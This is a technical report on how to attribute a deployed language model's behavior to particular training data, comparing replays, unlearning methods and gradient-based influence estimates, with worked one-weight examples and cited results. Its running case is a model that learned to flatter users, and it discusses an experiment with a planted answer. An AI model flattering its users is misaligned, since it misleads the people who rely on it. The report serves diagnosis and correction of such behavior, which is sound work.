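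Rege describes a compromise that lets the changed model influence data collection for a limited number of rounds, then collects data as the original model did. The error is the sum of the omitted rounds' contributions. A company could try a simpler version by regenerating the batches for the first few updates after the suspect batch and using the logged batches after that. In the one-weight example, regenerating only the third batch gives a final weight of 3.25 and an effect of −2.25, half the full effect. If regenerating the batch for one more update barely changes the result, that is some evidence that the company can stop, although the effects of a slow feedback loop might take longer to appear.

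### How reinforcement learning research limits the problem

Most attribution research in reinforcement learning has avoided regenerating data by studying a narrower question. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, point out that the data and the model depend on each other, and they consider retraining too computationally demanding. They therefore study one training round at a time. The model collects all of a round's data before the round's first update, so removing some of it can't change the rest. Within one round, replaying with the frozen log is therefore the same as replaying with regenerated data.

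Hu and colleagues checked their scores by going back to the start of a round, removing the data they had scored as harmful, and training that round again. The resulting models consistently performed better. Filtering every round this way matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies the same kind of filtering to language models. These methods can find data that harms the next update, but the company can't use them to determine whether update 40 caused behavior that appeared twenty updates later. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation.

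A sample's effect can change sign over several rounds of training. In LunarLander, a game in which the program lands a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful within their own round but improved the program's behavior several rounds later. Their earlier workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, had also followed samples over several rounds, but it held the later data fixed, so its target was a frozen-log replay.

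Liu and colleagues still reuse logged data in RINSE, their method for filtering out harmful samples. RINSE trains for up to five rounds, removes the samples with the worst scores, and repeats those rounds on the rest. They avoid longer windows because the logged data fits the retrained model less and less well. The training method normally penalizes each new model for moving away from the one that generated the data. In the repeated rounds, they instead penalize it for moving away from earlier versions from the same retraining. This makes sense for improving a model, but an exact frozen-log replay would have to keep the original penalty.

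An exact replay that removes an answer must also specify how to score the remaining ones. Nautiyal used GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group. Suppose one of four answers earned a bonus and the other three earned nothing. The original update made the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. If the replay removes the first answer and recalculates the comparison, the remaining rewards are all equal and the whole group drops out of the update. This shows what would have happened if the model had never generated that answer. If the replay instead keeps the logged comparison, the other three answers still contribute to the update, which isolates the effect of the removed answer's own gradient.

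### A language model that writes its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system in which nearly all the training data depends on the model. The model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and fine-tunes a copy of itself on them. The system then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Lists that lead to good answers become training examples for the model that writes the lists.

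Better lists led to more correct answers. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, 39.7% after training on the passage and its own lists, and 47.0% after two rounds of learning to write better lists.

Suppose one passage in the first round is suspect. A frozen-log replay would remove the lists about that passage but keep everything the original model wrote in the second round, along with the original choice of which lists were good enough to train on. That choice may no longer be right, because a list's score depends on how much it helped the model that trained on it. Zweiger and colleagues warn that data from an older version of the model can become stale for this reason, so they always generate and score the lists with the current model.

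In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the model also chose its own learning rate and number of passes through the data. A frozen-log replay would reuse these settings, which would normally belong to the execution log, even though a model trained without the suspect batch might have chosen others. A regenerated-data replay would have to repeat the whole loop. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, describes this loop, in which the model writes the proposed updates and the system applies them, builds a dataset from the results, and trains the model on it.

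Testing one list in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to fine-tune and test a model. A round with 50 passages and five lists per passage takes about two to three hours if the tests run one after another.

### What regeneration costs

For the company with daily updates, the 890 GPU-hours for a replay from day 100 cover only training on a frozen log. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If the model wrote all of its later training data, regenerating that data would raise the total to about 1,190 GPU-hours, or about 2,400 if the company generated five answers for each one it kept. The real figures would be higher, because GPUs work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

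Chance adds much more to the computation needed. Once the changed model writes a different answer, the logged random draws no longer correspond to the same choices, so a regenerated run is only one of many possible outcomes. The company therefore has to compare averages over several runs with and without the suspect batch, as it does when the record of random choices is lost.

These runs can vary widely. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with the same settings and different seeds gave the planted answer on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 30-point effect would take about 16 runs of each kind by Lehr's rule. At 1,190 GPU-hours each, the 32 runs would cost the company about $114,000.

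Human reactions are harder to regenerate. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trains its model Composer on the reactions of real users and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. At that rate, a 30-day month could contain 144 rounds of training, and the same users can't repeat that month with a different model. Cursor notes that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that simulated users introduce error. New raters or a test on today's users would provide real reactions, but from different people or at a different time.

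### Which replay to run

A frozen-log replay measures what the suspect batch contributed when all the later data is held fixed. It is the right test if the company plans to delete the batch and keep the rest of its training data, because it produces the model the company would then have.

A regenerated-data replay estimates what would have happened if the company had never trained on the batch. It is better than a frozen-log replay for judging whether the batch started the behavior and whether similar data is safe to use in the next model. The company should also run it when a frozen-log replay shows no effect and the later data came partly from the model. If the company can't regenerate the data, it can report the frozen-log result as the batch's effect with later data held fixed, and say that the batch's total effect is unknown.

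Running both can help the company decide what to fix. If the flattery survives the frozen-log replay but disappears with regenerated data, the model learned it from the later data, so the company would have to replace the flattering answers in updates 41 to 60 as well as delete update 40. If the flattery disappears in the frozen-log replay but returns with regenerated data, the changed model has learned it again from new feedback. The problem is then more likely to be the ratings or the reward model, and the next model could learn to flatter even without update 40.

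## Unlearning the suspect data instead of replaying

A replay from day 100 repeats almost nine months of updates to find out what one of them did. Unlearning is a substitute that takes much less compute. The investigator changes the finished model so that it resembles one never trained on the suspect batch, and measures the behavior before and after the change. The difference is an estimate of the replay effect.

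Researchers developed unlearning mainly to delete data, such as personal information that someone asks a company to erase. For that purpose, it is enough that the model no longer reveals the data. Attribution also requires an accurate estimate of how much the data changed the model. If a deletion replay would lower sycophancy by 2 points, an unlearning method that eliminates sycophancy gives a very poor estimate, even if the resulting model is useful.

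One training pass over day 100's data takes about 3.3 GPU-hours, compared with 890 for the replay. The simplest unlearning methods also don't need an execution log or an old checkpoint.

### Four ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed, so each step raises the loss on the suspect data instead of lowering it. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, call their version UnTrac. It starts from the finished weights, $\phi_0 = \theta_T$, and takes $n$ steps through batches $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of suspect data:

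$$\phi_i = \phi_{i-1} + \eta_i\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\phi_{i-1}) \qquad \text{estimated effect} = f(\phi_n) - f(\phi_0)$$

In UnTrac, $f$ is the loss on a set of test examples. An optimizer such as Adam can replace the plain gradient step.

UnTrac needs a separate run for every suspect. The reverse variant, UnTrac-Inv, needs only one, because it unlearns the test examples and measures how much the loss rises on each suspect dataset. This works because a small ascent step on a training batch $z$ changes the loss on a test batch $z'$ by about

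$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

and swapping $z$ and $z'$ gives the same number. The company with 60 updates could unlearn a set of flattering answers once and then check the data of all 60. The approximation is best with a few steps on large batches.

A company that stored the weight change from every step could instead subtract the suspect steps' changes from the finished model. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) mentions a method of this kind among earlier approaches without a strict guarantee. Unlike X's reversal of the most recent steps, subtracting an old update while keeping the later ones produces a model that no training run passed through.

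In the first version of *Unlearning at Scale*, X proposes a curvature-scaled correction for urgent deletion requests:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat H^{-1}\sum_{z \in F}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $F$ is the set of suspect examples and $\hat H$ estimates the curvature of the loss. By default, the program estimates one curvature value per weight from squared gradients. Dividing by the curvature moves a weight less if changing it would quickly harm the model's other predictions. A short round of training on retained data then repairs some of the damage. X's reported test results cover replay but not this correction.

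Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, show where such a step comes from. They minimize

$$-\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_T)^\top \hat H\,(\theta-\theta_T)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The first term rewards a higher loss on the unlearned example, and the second approximates the harm to everything else. Setting the derivative to zero, with the gradient taken at $\theta_T$, gives a step of $\frac{1}{N}\hat H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_T)$. The derivation assumes that training has reached a point where the average gradient is close to zero, which large language models often do not reach.

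Rewinding restores an earlier checkpoint and continues training on only the retained data. Mu and Klabjan's method restores the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end of a $T$-step run, trains for $K$ steps without the deleted data, and adds random noise to the final weights. The original training uses the whole dataset at every step, so the checkpoint already reflects the deleted data unless $K = T$, and the noise hides the influence that remains after retraining.

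Mu and Klabjan prove that the result is hard to tell apart from retraining. If $U$ is the unlearned model's weights and $R$ is the weights from retraining with the same noise, then for every set $S$ of possible weights

$$P(U \in S) \le e^{\epsilon} P(R \in S) + \delta$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ make the guarantee strong. The proof requires plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, gradients of limited size, and a limit $L$ on how fast they change. The necessary noise is proportional to

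$$h(K) = \left[\left(1+\frac{\eta L n}{n-m}\right)^{T-K}-1\right](1+\eta L)^K$$

for $m$ deleted examples out of $n$. If $\eta L = 0.01$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $m$ is tiny, rewinding 900 steps reduces the noise by only 37% compared with not rewinding at all. Rewinding 990 steps reduces it by 91%.

Noise that protects privacy also hides small effects, so an investigator would want to leave it out, but the guarantee doesn't hold without it. If the investigator rewinds to a checkpoint from before the suspect batch and follows the execution log from there, the method is the same as an ordinary deletion replay.

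### The one-weight run again

The one-weight model shows how far these estimates can be from the truth. In the run replayed by hand earlier, it trained on 2, 10, 2 and 2 with a learning rate of 0.5 and ended at 2.875.

| Method | Final weight | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion replay | 1.75 | −1.125 |
| Subtract the logged update | −1.625 | −4.5 |
| One ascent step on 10 | −0.6875 | −3.5625 |
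| One ascent step on 10, then two steps on 2 | 1.328 | −1.547 |
| Rewind to the end of step 2, then two steps on 2 | 2.875 | 0 |
| Rewind to the end of step 1, then one step on 2 | 1.5 | −1.375 |

Subtraction removes too much because, as the hand replay showed, most of the original update had already worn off.

The ascent step is wrong for a different reason. At the final weight, the gradient of the loss on 10 is $2.875 - 10 = -7.125$, so a step with learning rate 0.5 moves the weight by −3.5625. The size of this step depends on how far the final weight is from 10, not on how much of the original training on 10 is left. The gradient is large because later training pulled the weight back towards 2. A learning rate of 0.158 would have given the right answer, but an investigator would already need to know the replay effect to choose it. Dividing by the curvature changes nothing here, because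 the curvature is 1.

Brief training on retained data brings the ascent estimate much closer to the truth, but partly by luck. The same two steps would also change the original model's figure from 2.875 to 2.219. If both models get the extra training, the estimated effect is −0.89, which is too small. An investigator who uses this method should therefore give a copy of the original model the same extra training, or the comparison will include changes unrelated to the suspect data.

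Rewinding to the end of step 2 shows no effect, because that checkpoint already contains the suspect update. If no earlier checkpoint exists, Mu and Klabjan show how to undo plain gradient steps by calculation. In this model, doubling the weight and subtracting the step's training number undoes one step, which takes the weight from 2.875 back to 3.75, then 5.5, and finally 1. Each step back also doubles any rounding error.

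### How UnTrac compared with retraining

Isonuma and Titov tested UnTrac on two language models in 2024. They first fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL on a mixture of four datasets with 256 examples each. Two datasets taught a task similar to the test task, such as naming the next number, and two taught an unrelated one. Within each pair, only one dataset used the same answer format as the test. They then retrained the model without each dataset in turn.

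UnTrac correctly ranked both similar tasks above both unrelated ones. But it ranked the unrelated task with the matching format third, although retraining showed it was the least influential by a small margin. UnTrac made the same error on a second set of tasks, probably because unlearning the dataset also damaged the model's ability to answer in the format the test required. Isonuma and Titov foresaw this problem and consider its effect slight.

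In their harder test, they pretrained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on eight text collections, including books, news and Wikipedia. They measured how each collection affected the model's tendency to produce toxic text (ToxiGen), gender bias (WinoBias) and false answers (TruthfulQA). The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

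| Test | UnTrac, equal collections | UnTrac-Inv, equal collections | UnTrac, unequal collections | UnTrac-Inv, unequal collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

These correlations were mostly higher than those of the gradient-based estimates Isonuma and Titov compared, some of which were negative. They are still modest, since at a correlation of 0.42, a straight-line fit to the estimates explains only about 18% of the variation in the true effects. Eight training collections are also too few for a statistically significant result, so Isonuma and Titov divided each test into parts and averaged the correlations. That reduces noise from the test questions but doesn't add training collections.

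The true effects in this experiment also differ from replay effects. Each retrained model took as many steps as the original, with other text replacing the removed collection, so the experiment measures whether that kind of text matters in general.

Changing the optimizer could reverse the sign of UnTrac's correlation with retraining, which on ToxiGen was 0.42 with Adam and −0.15 with plain SGD. Isonuma and Titov chose their settings by comparing ToxiGen estimates with retraining, then kept them for the other tests. An investigator who has not retrained anything cannot choose settings this way. Isonuma and Titov do not claim that the method is ready for practical use.

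### Later tests on images and music

Later tests have mostly used image and music generators. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) unlearned whole groups of images and compared the results with models retrained without each group. Its method trains the model to treat the removed images as it would treat similar images from the remaining groups, rather than simply raising the loss on them. A second loss term keeps the model's other predictions unchanged.

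One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to find which class had contributed most to each of 2,048 generated images. Unlearning and retraining gave the same answer for 72.7% of the images, against 10% expected by chance. Choosing the class whose photographs looked most similar matched retraining on 66.2%. Unlearning took about two hours in total, compared with 208 for retraining. But with a different published forgetting rule, its agreement with retraining fell to 61.9%, below the similarity method.

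Murata and colleagues also tested 16 artistic styles in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The retrained models all started from the same pretrained checkpoint, as the company's replays would. The method agreed with retraining on the most important style 45.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for similarity. It was worse at ranking all the influences, with rank correlations of only 0.24 for styles and 0.27 for photograph classes.

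*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) takes the reverse approach, as UnTrac-Inv does. The method unlearns a generated image and finds the training images that the model forgets along with it. When the researchers retrained without the top-ranked images, the new model could no longer produce the generated image.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, found that method much less reliable. For each of 20 generated images, they removed the 2% of training images with the highest scores, retrained from scratch, and generated the images again with the same random seeds. They repeated this six times and compared the changes with those caused by removing random images. In this comparison, a score of 0.5 means the chosen images mattered no more than random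 ones.

| Dataset | Serrà and colleagues' method | Best gradient-based method | Two earlier unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.54 and 0.55 |
| ArtBench10 (paintings) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 and 0.51 |
| COCO (captioned photographs) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 and 0.53 |

The second score in the last column is for the 2024 method, and it is close to chance on all three datasets. Serrà and colleagues reimplemented the method and tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10, which may have put it at a disadvantage on other datasets.

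One method unlearns a generated image while continuing to train on the original data, then compares each training image's loss before and after, using the same random noise both times. Using different noise lowered the scores on COCO by an average of 19%, more than any other change tested. As in a replay, sharing the randomness keeps random differences out of the comparison.

The evidence for music is weaker. Choi and colleagues applied unlearning to a generator trained on 115,000 tracks, but they did not retrain it with any tracks left out. Instead, they unlearned 40 training tracks one at a time and checked whether the loss on each rose more than the loss on any other track. With the best settings, it always did. When they included the silence used to pad short recordings, the unlearned track's loss increase ranked only 6,616th on average.

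This check can expose a broken method, but it can't show that the method finds the tracks that influenced a new piece of music. A track can rank first for its own removal even if the method is wrong about every other track. Complete Music Update (2026), a trade publication, noted a large gap between a Nikkei headline about this research and what the paper demonstrates. *ARIA* (2026), a later framework for music attribution, leaves establishing the causal influence of individual tracks to future work.

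### What 75 training runs say about one comparison

An unlearning method that works on one model may fail on another trained by the same recipe. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds, then ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained model. They measured accuracy on the class that the model was supposed to forget. If $I$ is the number of trained models and $J$ is the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

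$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Repeating the unlearning reduces only the second term. For UNSIR, one of the methods, the two variances averaged 38.6 and 22.9 when the researchers removed a whole class, so a single unlearning run has a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. Averaging ten runs on the same model reduces this to 6.4, and no number of runs could reduce it below 6.2.

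Unlearning methods without any randomness can be especially misleading when tested on only one trained model. Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code of one such method, which shrinks the weights most important to the unwanted data. The corrected version always gave the same result on the same model, but accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points across trained models. They did not retune the method's settings after the correction, so a tuned version might vary less.

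Estimating the average accuracy to within one point, with 95% confidence, would take an average of 184 trained models for UNSIR and about 1,750 for the corrected method. Another method, which gives the unwanted examples random labels, needed only one. A smaller test with five versions of Llama 3.2 1B showed the same problem in language models. Some results for gradient ascent covered nearly the whole range from failure to success.

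Even if a published test showed that unlearning matched retraining on one language model, the company wouldn't know how large the error is on its own model, and running the unlearning ten times wouldn't measure that error. The company could check the method on its own update history by replaying several recent removals and comparing the results with the unlearning estimates. A deletion replay for day 360 takes only about 20 GPU-hours. Good agreement would be encouraging, although errors may be larger for old data because later training has had more time to change that data's effect.

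### How unlearning can mislead

Unlearning can damage abilities that the model learned from both the suspect data and other data. Day 100's flattering conversations also contain ordinary grammar, facts and polite phrases, and gradient ascent raises the loss on all of them. If the model starts to write nonsense, it will flatter less, wherever the flattery came from. The company should also test unrelated skills and unlearn an ordinary batch of the same size as a control.

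Unlearning can overestimate a batch's effect because it may remove the behavior itself rather than just that batch's contribution. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that near-duplicates of deleted data can preserve a model's behavior even after exact retraining. If day 112 repeats the flattery of day 103, a replay without day 103 might not stop the flattery, because day 112 would still teach it. Gradient ascent on day 103 alone could stop it, because it pushes against what both days taught. This can help find suspect data, but the result is not the effect a replay would measure for either day.

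Unlearning may also suppress the behavior without removing it. Suppose the behavior's strength is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 in the original model. Unlearning might set $b$ to 0 and leave $a$ at 1, while a model that never learned the behavior might have both weights at 0.1. Both models show almost none of the behavior, with strengths of 0 and 0.01. But if we train each model for one step with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, which pulls the strength towards 1, and learning rate 0.5, the strength rises to 0.5 in the unlearned model and only to 0.02 in the other.

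Comparing the two models before that step would miss this difference. To look for it, the company could briefly train both the unlearned model and a model from a deletion replay on the same few flattering answers. If flattery returns much faster in the unlearned model, the two are less alike than their first test scores suggest. The company should then be especially careful about deploying the unlearned model, because a later update could easily bring the flattery back.

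Deciding when to stop the ascent may be the hardest part of estimating an effect's size. In the one-weight model, the estimated effect is −3.56 after one step, −8.91 after two, and −16.92 after three. The loss has no upper limit, so the estimate never converges.

Serrà and colleagues stop unlearning when the loss on the image reaches 95% of an untrained network's loss. This prevents extreme changes, and replacing their loss limit and stopping rule with a fixed number of steps made their rankings about 4% worse. But the rule still wouldn't give the right effect size. In the one-weight model, an untrained weight of 0 has a loss of 50 on the number 10, so unlearning would stop at a loss of 47.5 and estimate an effect of −2.62. The model from the deletion replay has a loss of only 34.0, because training on the other numbers also moved its weight closer to 10. Similarly, a language model that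 has never seen a conversation can still predict much of it from its knowledge of English.

A better stopping point is the loss that a model trained without the batch would have. Mu and Klabjan describe an earlier method, SCRUB+Rewind, that returns to a point where the error on the unwanted data is "just high enough". The company could estimate the target loss from similar conversations that the model has never trained on. In the one-weight model, matching the replayed model's loss gives exactly the right weight, but in a network with billions of weights, many combinations of weights give the same loss on a batch, so matching the loss is only a partial check.

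### Ranking the suspects before replaying

These problems matter less if unlearning is only a way to choose which batches to replay first. Each replay then measures the batch's actual effect, so errors in the size of the unlearning estimates do no harm as long as the real causes rank near the top.

Suppose the company again suspects the 16 updates from day 100 to day 115. Unlearning each one separately takes about 54 GPU-hours in total. Replaying without each of the three top-ranked updates in turn takes about 2,600 more, compared with 13,800 for all 16. The company should still run the joint replay without any of the 16, because it can show that the ranking missed a cause. That replay takes about 840 GPU-hours.

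Replaying only the top suspect would not be enough, because the top-ranked style was wrong more than half the time in Murata and colleagues' test with 16 artistic styles.

Some data may also rank high for every behavior. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, studied gradient-based scores for music generators and found in every case they tested that some influence was common to all outputs. They separate it out by subtracting each training example's average score across all outputs. The company could likewise unlearn each update, measure how much unrelated behaviors change, and look for updates with an unusually large effect on flattery by comparison. This may not always be necessary, since in Serrà and colleagues' image models the top-ranked training images for different outputs overlapped little more than random choices would.

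For deletion requests, X describes a gate that decides when a quick correction is not good enough. After the curvature-scaled step and the brief training, the program runs five kinds of test:

- whether an attacker can tell that the deleted examples were in the training data
- whether the model has memorized planted test phrases
- whether prompts can extract the deleted text
- whether the model recalls close variants of it
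- whether its general performance has stayed within set limits

If any test fails, the program starts an exact replay. Until then, X treats the corrected model as a temporary substitute.

Such a gate needs thresholds based on real retraining. In a small test, X required the attacker's score to be near 0.5, the value for random guessing. The attacker scored 0.411 on a model retrained without the deleted data, so that model would have failed. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) reports results for a test of whether groups of 1,000 examples were in the training data. On a retrained model, the test correctly classified 87% or 94% of the deleted groups as unseen, depending on the setup, so it would be unreasonable to require a perfect score from an unlearned model.

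Passing X's gate would also provide little evidence about attribution, because the tests check for traces of the data and don't measure the size of its effect. For the sycophantic model, the company should run a replay if the ranking changes with the stopping point, if unrelated skills decline, or if unlearning a control batch reduces flattery almost as much. It should also run one before it clears or blames a dataset, even if every test passes.

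## Estimates computed from the logged run and how well they predict replay

A replay measures the effect of one removal. An investigator can use the same log and checkpoints to estimate the effect of every possible single removal at once, by working backward through the training steps. These estimates follow the original run's path, whereas unlearning starts from the finished weights.

Suppose each training example has a data weight that multiplies its loss. The weight is 1 in the original run and 0 for deleted examples in a deletion replay. Any score $f$ of the finished model depends on these weights. We can estimate the replay effect by taking the slope of $f$ at 1 and extending it in a straight line to 0. Running the deletion replay gives the actual effect, which we can compare with the estimate.

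### The formula for plain SGD

For an example $z$ in the batch at step $s$, Hara and colleagues derived

$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\big]\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta_s)$$

The last term is the example's gradient when the model trained on it. Multiplied by $\eta_s/|B_s|$, it gives the difference in weights that removing the example makes at that step. Each factor in the brackets carries this difference through one later step, where $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The term $\nabla f(\theta_T)$ converts the final difference in weights into a difference in the score. Hara and colleagues called the true difference in weights SGD-influence, but later papers use the name for the estimate.

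In the one-weight run on 2, 10, 2 and 2, the weight was 1 just before the model trained on 10, so the gradient was −9. The learning rate is 0.5, and each of the two later steps multiplies the effect by 0.5. If $f$ is the weight itself, the estimate is $0.5 \times (-9) \times 0.5^2 = -1.125$, which exactly equals the replay effect.

The program can compute the estimates for all batches in one backward pass through the run. It starts with $u = \nabla f(\theta_T)$ at the end of the run. At each step it multiplies $u$ by the learning rate and the batch's gradient to get that batch's estimate, then multiplies $u$ by $I - \eta_t H_t$ and moves to the previous step.

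| Step | Training number | Gradient | $u$ | Estimated effect on $w$ | Replay effect on $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 10 | −9 | 0.25 | −1.125 | −1.125 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

All four estimates are exact because the loss is quadratic. Its curvature is the same everywhere, so the original run and every replay have the same factors. In a neural network the curvature changes with the weights, but the formula uses only the curvature along the original run.

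Even in this simple model, the estimate is wrong for other scores. If $f$ is the loss on the number 2, the estimate is $0.875 \times (-1.125) = -0.98$, but the replay effect is −0.35. They differ because the loss is curved and the formula uses only its slope at the original model's weight.

Summing the estimates for individual batches also doesn't give the effect of removing several together. Removing both the 10 and the last 2 changes the final weight by −1.375, but the effects of removing each separately sum to only −0.25. The last step halved the effect of the 10, and removing that step also removes the halving.

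The formula can miss a large effect. In the earlier example with two low points, the suspect batch moved the weight from 0.01 to −0.01, so the original run ended at −1 and the replay at 1. For each later step, the formula multiplies by $1.5 - 1.5w^2$, which falls to zero as the weight settles at −1. After 15 steps the estimated effect is about 0.00001, while the true effect is 2. The estimate is right for a slightly smaller push, which would have barely changed the final weight, but removing the whole push sends the run to the other low point.

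Hara and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error for losses like those of neural networks. The bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even though their proof assumes a lower learning rate for longer runs. It therefore gives little assurance about long runs, and only retraining can show how accurate the estimates are.

### Rebuilding the intermediate states

The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, and Hara and colleagues' program stores the weights each time. If each of the company's daily updates takes 300 steps, the 266 updates since day 100 contain about 80,000 steps. Storing a full 112 GB checkpoint for every step would take about 9 petabytes.

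Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solve this with an algorithm called REPLAY. It stores a few states and rebuilds the others by running the training again:

1. It divides the run into $k$ segments and stores the state at the start of each.
2. It reruns the last segment, divides that into $k$ smaller segments, and stores the state at the start of each of those.
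3. It continues until it has $k$ consecutive states, works backward through them, deletes them, and rebuilds the group before them.

For a run of $T$ steps, this requires storing at most about $k\log_k T$ states at a time and making $\log_k T$ extra passes through training. With $k = 43$, the company would need about 129 states, or 14 TB, and three extra passes.

REPLAY works only if it rebuilds the same states the original run went through, so it needs the same records and deterministic arithmetic as a deletion replay. If an identity replay fails, the estimates describe a slightly different run from the one that produced the deployed model.

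In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) use REPLAY to compute the slope for every training example. Their method differentiates the actual optimizer steps, including the running averages, so the slope is exact apart from rounding. The only approximation is extrapolating linearly from the slope to predict the effect of removing an example. They call the task single-model data attribution because it concerns one model rather than an average over seeds.

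### Testing the estimates by retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom judge their estimates with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester picks $M$ random subsets of the training data, for example 1% of the examples each, and retrains the model once without each subset. The estimator predicts each result by adding up the estimated effects of the removed examples. The score is then

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big([\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_M],\,[f_1,\dots,f_M]\big)$$

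where $\hat f_i$ is the predicted result without subset $i$, $f_i$ is the measured one, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. An LDS of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 is what guessing would give. Only the order counts, so an estimator that made every effect ten times too large could still score 1.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, while existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in size to the true losses. They became less accurate when 20% of the data was removed, because the straight-line approximation is then applied further from the original run.

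For each score $f$, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. The company would need roughly 2,700 to 4,500 GPU-hours to estimate the effects of all the data since day 100 on one score. A separate replay for each of the 266 updates would take about 119,000 GPU-hours.

The score has to change smoothly with the weights, but the share of flattering answers jumps whenever one answer changes. The company could instead use the average log probability of a fixed set of flattering answers, minus the average for plain answers to the same questions. This is a single number, so one backward pass covers all the test questions.

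The training also has to be smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gave infinite or useless slopes. One problem is that optimizers like AdamW divide by $\sqrt{v}$, whose slope is infinite at $v = 0$. Adding a small constant under the square root fixes this but changes the training, so the original run must have used it too. A company that wants exact slopes later should choose a smooth training setup before the run.

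Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training are enough to make the rest of training smooth. The method can't then attribute anything to those first steps, but that would matter little to a company updating a finished model. They still used the added constant when fine-tuning Gemma-2B.

### Accounting for AdamW

A less demanding approach approximates the curvature in Hara and colleagues' formula, but the formula assumes plain SGD. Deng and colleagues show how much this assumption matters for models trained with AdamW, whose running averages also carry the effect of removing data into later steps.

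Their method, AdamW-influence, follows the changes in the weights and in both averages. A dot marks how fast a quantity changes as the removed example's data weight falls from 1:

$$\dot m_t = \beta_1 \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t \qquad \dot v_t = \beta_2 \dot v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\dot g_t$$

At the suspect step, $\dot g_t$ is the negative of the example's share of the batch gradient. At later steps it is $H_t\dot\theta_t$, because the changed weights give a different gradient on the same data. Differentiating AdamW's update rule then gives the next $\dot\theta$. To save memory on large models, the program tracks only a random subset of the weights and averages the results from several subsets.

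Deng and colleagues tested the estimates for each language model by removing 50 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and retraining with everything else unchanged. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects on the loss.

| Model and training | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 48 steps on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
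| | 0.00005 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 64 steps on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimizer roughly doubled most of the correlations. AdamW-influence's advantage reversed when Deng and colleagues trained small image classifiers with SGD, so it is better only for models trained with AdamW.

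Each step adds an error because the estimate treats a curved path as straight, and a higher learning rate makes both the steps and the errors larger. The best result for Llama used a very low rate. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model at a rate 80 times higher in another experiment, on choosing training data. The table provides no evidence that the correlation would reach 0.67 at that rate.

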